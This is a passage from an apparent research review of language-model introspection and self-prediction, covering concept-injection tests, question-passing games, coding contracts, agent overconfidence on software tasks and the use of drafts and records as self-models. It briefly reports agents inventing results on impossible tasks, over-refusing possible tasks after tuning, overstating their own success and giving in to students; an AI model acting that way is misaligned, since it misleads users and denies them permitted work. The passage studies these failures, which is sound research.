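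This control shows that the models' reports aren't specific to injections, but it doesn't rule out monitoring. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. A person may notice that he keeps thinking about bread and not know whether someone suggested it. An obsessive prompt also changes the model's activations, so a monitor that detected unusual activations should respond to both the prompt and an injection.

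Singh and colleagues raise a different problem for experiments that don't alter the model. In one such experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model, then gave the model labeled examples and had it label new sentences. The model could have done this by finding a pattern in the text, without knowledge of its own activations, because simple classifiers that used only the model's initial representation of the words did as well or better.

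*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an injection test that makes some simpler explanations less likely. The researchers gave a model ten numbered or lettered words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which position they had altered. The text was always the same, so it couldn't reveal the position, and neither could a general tendency to say yes. Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time, while the three models tested averaged 44% to 66%. Performance stayed low when the researchers printed the concept word at the position instead of injecting it.

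The test somewhat overstates the models' ability, because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. One model, a small Llama, also falsely reported a position in 37% of trials without an injection. But the design let the researchers trace how models produce their reports. Models compute attention in many separate units called heads. In each model, a group of 32 heads, about 3% or 4% of the total, influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers reset the 32 heads to their state without an injection, the model tended to report nothing, even when the later heads had information about the position.

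*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar arrangement in Gemma 3 27B. By default, certain features promote the answer "no". An injection activates earlier features that suppress these "no" features, which allows the model to answer "yes". Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one. In another model whose training stages are public, detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

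A model can detect more than it reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter had a similar effect, since in both cases the models contained information they didn't report when asked.

The ability may also be narrow. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected vectors for pain instead of ordinary concepts, and models generally didn't report them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews the known weaknesses of injection tests and finds no earlier study that combined all the controls. The circuits in Gemma and in Zou and colleagues' models are good evidence that a report can depend on an internal change, but researchers made that change, and models rarely encounter anything like it in ordinary use.

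### Forecasting a particular situation

Professor Procrastinate needed to know that he writes most of the reviews he agrees to in summer but few of those he agrees to during term. A shared direction would be like a general belief that he procrastinates. The belief could correctly lower his estimate of how likely he is to write a review, and it would change if his habit did, but the estimate would be the same in summer as during term. The trained trigger shows that a model's self-report can stay the same across situations even when the behavior it describes does not.

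Monitoring responds only to the present situation. It would help the professor if he had already formed an intention that he could detect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey gives some evidence that models use such information. In one experiment, he inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the inserted word, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended.

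Lindsey takes this as a sign that the model checks its earlier activations to decide whether an output was its own. Alternatively, the injection may just have made bread seem relevant to the conversation. Either way, the model is judging something it has apparently already said. A model that is planning instead has to predict what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, perhaps after an action it will decide not to take, and there may be no intention to detect.

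Self-simulation is the best candidate mechanism for such forecasts. If a model computes its answer to a described situation, its forecasts will vary with the situation and change when its policy does. However, self-simulation has the least direct evidence of the mechanisms, and it depends on how the situation is described. If the professor's request will arrive with a 40-page paper and three emails from the student, a one-line summary may lead the model to simulate a response to the wrong situation.

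Simulating one answer is also not enough to show how often a behavior occurs. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models that learned to predict single answers hardly got better at describing how often their behaviors occur. A model could estimate a rate by simulating one situation at a time in writing, so that it wouldn't have to fit all the simulations into a single pass through its layers.

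## Whether models use self-predictions when they choose

A language model can describe its own behavior correctly and still choose as if the description were false. The self-prediction and the decision usually come from different prompts, and the computation that produces one may play no part in the other. To show that a model uses self-predictions when it plans, an experiment has to offer a choice where the best option depends on the model's own behavior, then check that the model picks the option that is best given its prediction.

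Experiments that let a model choose which questions to skip don't require it to describe itself. This is useful because its training text contains many plausible self-descriptions that it could repeat. But the model may skip hard questions only because they look hard, so these experiments need to control for visible difficulty.

### Passing on a question

To test whether animals can judge their own uncertainty, psychologists let them opt out of difficult trials. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this test into a game for language models. A model first answers a set of hard questions. It then sees the questions again and either answers each one or passes it to a teammate, whose earlier results appear in the prompt. The goal is for the model and its teammate to get as many right answers as possible in total.

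Suppose the model gets 50% of the questions right and the teammate has a 60% chance of getting any question right. The team scores 60% if the model passes every question to the teammate, and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 80\%$ if it passes only the questions it would get wrong. To score above 60%, the model has to distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

Of the 17 models Ackerman tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ever on a team that scored higher than its better player would have alone. The team did so by 5.4 percentage points on multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better player would have. Some models rarely passed a question even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always answered too many questions themselves.

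The models' decisions were still somewhat related to their own ability. Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, length and similar features, and for some models also for their estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models were still more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly before, though the correlation never exceeded 0.3. When he replaced correctness with how widely the model had spread its probability over the possible answers, the correlation came close to 0.5 for the best model.

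Visible cues often mattered at least as much as uncertainty, and models misread some of them. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Passing might also correlate with uncertainty simply because the option to pass may be the most probable output when no answer has a high probability. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model output only its decision to answer or pass, and models could still succeed.

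These controls aren't conclusive, because a question can be hard for language models in ways that human ratings and question length don't capture. A stronger control would use another model's results on the same questions. If those results predicted the first model's decisions as well as its own results do, then to make those decisions the first model would need only a sense of what language models find hard.

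### Avoiding one's own answer

In Ackerman's other game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt says that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. The question's difficulty doesn't help, because it doesn't indicate which option to avoid.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman compared how often they did so when told their answer was wrong and when told only that it had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what perfect self-prediction would allow. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed an increase on both sets of multiple-choice questions that random guessing, picking implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain. When these models switched,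 they tended to choose what had been their second most likely answer.

This is some of the best evidence that a model without self-prediction training can use a prediction of its own output, although Binder and colleagues found that such training hardly helped copies of a model coordinate. A simpler explanation is that a model told that someone got a question wrong might avoid the most tempting answer, which will often be its own. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a different model's answer was wrong. If it moved away from its own first choice just as often, self-prediction wouldn't be needed to explain the behavior.

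### Taking on work that might fail

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. A model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined, with its earlier contracts and their results in the prompt. Half the contracts were within its ability, so accepting or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

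All the models overestimated their chances, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half of the contracts and its profits rose, but it didn't get better at telling which ones it could complete.

It may seem odd that a model can earn more without better judgment. If it accepts a share $s$ of the contracts it can complete and a share $f$ of those it can't, its average profit per contract in dollars is

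$$\tfrac{1}{2}(s - f)$$

A very confident model might accept 98% of the first kind and 90% of the second, for a profit of 4 cents. If it told them apart equally well but applied a stricter standard, it might accept 65% and 35%, for a profit of 15 cents. The confident model's forecasts contained useful information, but most were so high that it accepted anyway.

Barkan and colleagues found that every model's decisions fitted its forecasts well. Each model accepted contracts when its confidence was above some level and declined them when it was below. A planner should do this, but the prompt made it easy by having the model write its forecast immediately before its decision, in the same reply, where it could read the number it had just written. The result doesn't show that a model would consult a forecast without being asked to make one.

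The experiment also doesn't show that the forecasts were about the model itself. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models could do and 193 that none of them could, so that every model would get the same contracts. On these tasks, a model that knows which tasks are hard for language models in general can predict its success as well as one that knows its own ability. Contracts that only some models can complete would show which kind of knowledge a model is using.

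### Difficulty or self-knowledge

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. It reports that the two were about equally good at predicting either model's correctness, and concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness.

But models often succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide such knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer correctly. Across all the questions, classifiers given another model's hidden states did about as well as those given the model's own. But pairs of the three small models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the factual questions where they differed,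 a model's own hidden states were better predictors by about 5%, but they had no advantage on the mathematical ones.

So a model can contain information about its own factual knowledge that isn't just a measure of difficulty. But Ashuach and colleagues used classifiers to extract that information, and the models didn't have to use it in a decision.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. A model's confidence in its first answer strongly predicted whether it would later abstain, with an effect roughly ten times larger than that of the alternatives they considered. One alternative was question difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered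 correctly over 20 runs, so for the other three models this measure came from a different model's results.

The researchers then added a steering vector for high or low confidence to Gemma 3 27B's activations. Steering toward high confidence made the model abstain less, and steering toward low confidence made it abstain more. This causal evidence is partly circular because they built the vector by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where that preference was slight. The vector may therefore represent the inclination to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

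Confidence can also guide a choice without improving it. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, models' stated confidence helped predict whether they would abstain, even though it was worse than their answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also finds that stated confidence is more closely tied to whether a model will commit to an answer than to whether the answer is right. A model like this may predict its own behavior quite well and still accept the wrong contracts.

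### Forecasting success on long tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts for tasks longer than writing a program in one reply. The 100 software tasks required changes to several files and up to about 15 minutes of work. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work, during it and after seeing the proposed solution. The last two columns give the chance that a task the model solved got a higher estimate than one it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

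| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Gemini's estimates before starting a task averaged 99%, so they could vary almost not at all between tasks. The three models' estimates also seem to reflect the task more than the model. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

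A planner with a record of its past results could correct for this optimism. Kaddour and colleagues found that rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates against known outcomes nearly eliminated the average gap between confidence and success. But because the estimates barely separated success from failure, most of the corrected estimates would be close to 35%. A planner could use them to decide whether to take on this kind of work at all, but not to choose which tasks to do.

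Models didn't get much better at predicting their success as they worked through a task. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell somewhat more on tasks where Claude succeeded than on tasks where it failed. In Barkan and colleagues' test on long software tasks, Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked. Models that reasoned before acting were no better at forecasting than models that didn't. Asking a copy of the model to look for bugs in the finished work brought the estimates closer to the actual results, though for GPT-5.2-Codex it only lowered them all by about the same amount.

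Newer models have replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, so the scores may not describe current systems. Training can also improve such forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that rewarding a weak agent for step-by-step confidence that matches the eventual outcome turns its confidence into a reliable early sign of success or failure. Researchers would have to compare the agent's forecasts with another model's for the same attempts to show that the agent had learned about itself. They would also have to let it stop or change course to show that it could use the forecasts to plan.

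### Recognizing a limit without acting on it

A model may estimate its chance of success well without using the estimate to decide what to do next. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models before and after solving problems to rate their chance of being right. The ratings were related to actual success, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when their ratings were low.

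The researchers then wrote a program that used the ratings to decide when to accept Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer and when to make it try again. After learning from 100 problems, the program raised accuracy on 1,859 new ones from 48.3% to 56.9%. Extra attempts explain part of the gain, but the ratings also helped direct those attempts to where they were useful. Always making four attempts and combining them reached only 53.7%, at almost twice the cost.

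The ratings may mostly have measured the difficulty of the problem, though. Cao and colleagues note that ratings often varied little between attempts at the same problem and didn't reliably identify the best answer. A rating that depends on the problem but not the attempt gives little information about what the model has just done. Running the same program on another model's ratings would be the decisive test.

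Newer agents also fail to act on limits they recognize. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave GPT-5.5 impossible tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but formally declined for the right reason, without inventing a result, in only 26. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) credits agents for stopping on an impossible task or completing a possible one. GPT-5.5 averaged 61.2%, the highest score of the nine models listed.

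Neither study tests self-knowledge, because a task with missing records is impossible for everyone. But Chen and colleagues show that moving from judgment to action can be hard, because an agent can learn to decline tasks without learning when it should. They adjusted the software around the model, including its prompts and stopping rules, to reward correct refusals. In simulated customer service for a shop, this raised correct refusals from 42.2% to 60.9% on the tasks used for tuning. On new tasks, correct refusals stayed at 25.0%, while the share of possible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

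### Predicting oneself after a change

A planner sometimes needs to know how it would behave after a change that hasn't happened yet. For example, the tutor that gives in to students might have to decide today whether to pay for checks next month, when the school will instruct it to be more encouraging. Binder and colleagues asked models for predictions only after changing their behavior. Zeng and colleagues came closer. They showed models a misleading addition to a math problem and asked whether it would change their answers, but the addition applied only to that problem. Neither experiment told a model about a lasting change, asked it to predict its behavior afterwards, and then made the change.

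A study could test this using the tutor's choice of whether to buy a check. Suppose the tutor gives in to 5% of mathematics students, a lapse still costs $10 and a check $1, and researchers plan to add an instruction that may raise the rate. The tutor should buy the check if the rate would rise to 20%, for an expected loss of $2, but not if it would rise only to 7%, for an expected loss of 70 cents. The researchers would describe the instruction to the tutor and record its forecast and whether it buys the check. They would then add the instruction, measure the new rate, and repeat the test with many instructions and subjects.

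The researchers should score the forecasts on the change in the rate, $R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}$. Otherwise, a tutor that always predicted no change could score well by knowing its present behavior. They would also ask the tutor how the instruction affects AI assistants in general, and ask a second model to forecast the tutor's new rate from the same information. Instructions that affect different models differently would be the most useful, since general knowledge couldn't predict their effects.

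Predicting the effects of further training would be a harder test, because a model can try out an instruction by following it in a draft but can't run weights it doesn't have yet. Researchers could show the model a sample of the training examples and ask how often it would show some behavior afterwards. If the examples directly demonstrate the behavior, anyone could infer the answer from them, so asking about side effects would be more revealing. For example, in *Strangers to Themselves*, training models to predict their own rates changed Llama's tendency to say yes far more than Gemma's. A model that could predict the size of its own change would know something about itself beyond how AI assistants generally behave.

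### Drafting the answer first

A model may not need access to its internal states to predict its own behavior, because it could write out the answer it would give and read it. *Me, Myself, and π* bans written reasoning from its tests for this reason, but a model planning outside those tests can still use this method.

Drafts work best for single short answers. Estimating a rate takes many of them. If the tutor really gives in 5% of the time, ten drafts will contain no lapse about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. With $n$ independent drafts and a true rate $p$, the typical error is

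$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for 100 drafts is about 2 percentage points. That would usually be enough to show that the rate is below 10%, but the tutor also has to imagine realistic students. Blandfort and Pawar's invented scenarios were mostly poor guides to how models behaved in the real ones.

For long tasks, a faithful draft may take as much work as the task itself. The professor could find out whether he would finish the review by trying to write it, but then he would no longer need a forecast. A draft may also change what the system does later if the system can still read it, much as the professor's forecast changed how hard he worked.

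A draft can still be part of a functional self-model, because it comes from the system's own policy, depends on the situation and changes whenever the policy does. It counts as an internal representation if the system includes its working notes, and it then plays the same part as the simulation that the four-legged robot ran before choosing a gait. But the system has to treat the draft as a forecast. A model that only corrects a mistake in its draft is editing, whereas it is using the draft to predict itself if it concludes that it would probably make the same mistake next week and arranges a check.

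### Consulting a record

A record of past behavior gives rates with less new work, since the system has already acted. The record is also specific to the system, but it is hard to use well. Barkan and colleagues' models could see their own successes and failures and still expected to succeed more than half the time. A program that just counted the failures would have made a better overall estimate.

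A planner could give its record to another system and use the resulting forecast, since an outside model often forecasts better from a model's record than the model itself does. *Strangers to Themselves* shows that the difference depends on the behavior. When forecasting how often models would assert things they didn't believe, models reading their own records reached an average correlation of 0.21, while the outside analyst reached 0.66. For giving in to pushback, the two were almost equal, at 0.38 and 0.37.

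A record, unlike a draft, stays the same when the policy changes. Suppose the tutor gave in in 5% of 100 old conversations and 30% of the 20 conversations since its last training. Overall, it gave in in 11 of 120 conversations, or about 9%. From that rate the tutor would conclude that it doesn't need the check, although its recent behavior suggests that it does. It has to know when its policy changed and give the older entries less weight. It also has to decide which past situations resemble the new one, and a table of results isn't enough for that.

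A record becomes part of a functional self-model when the system keeps it current, finds the entries that fit the situation and uses them to adjust its decisions. Accuracy alone is not enough. The self-model then belongs to the whole system. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the language model supplied confidence ratings, and a separate program that had learned to interpret them decided when to try again. The combined system used information about its own performance to choose, but the language model itself reasoned for about as long whether its confidence was high or low.
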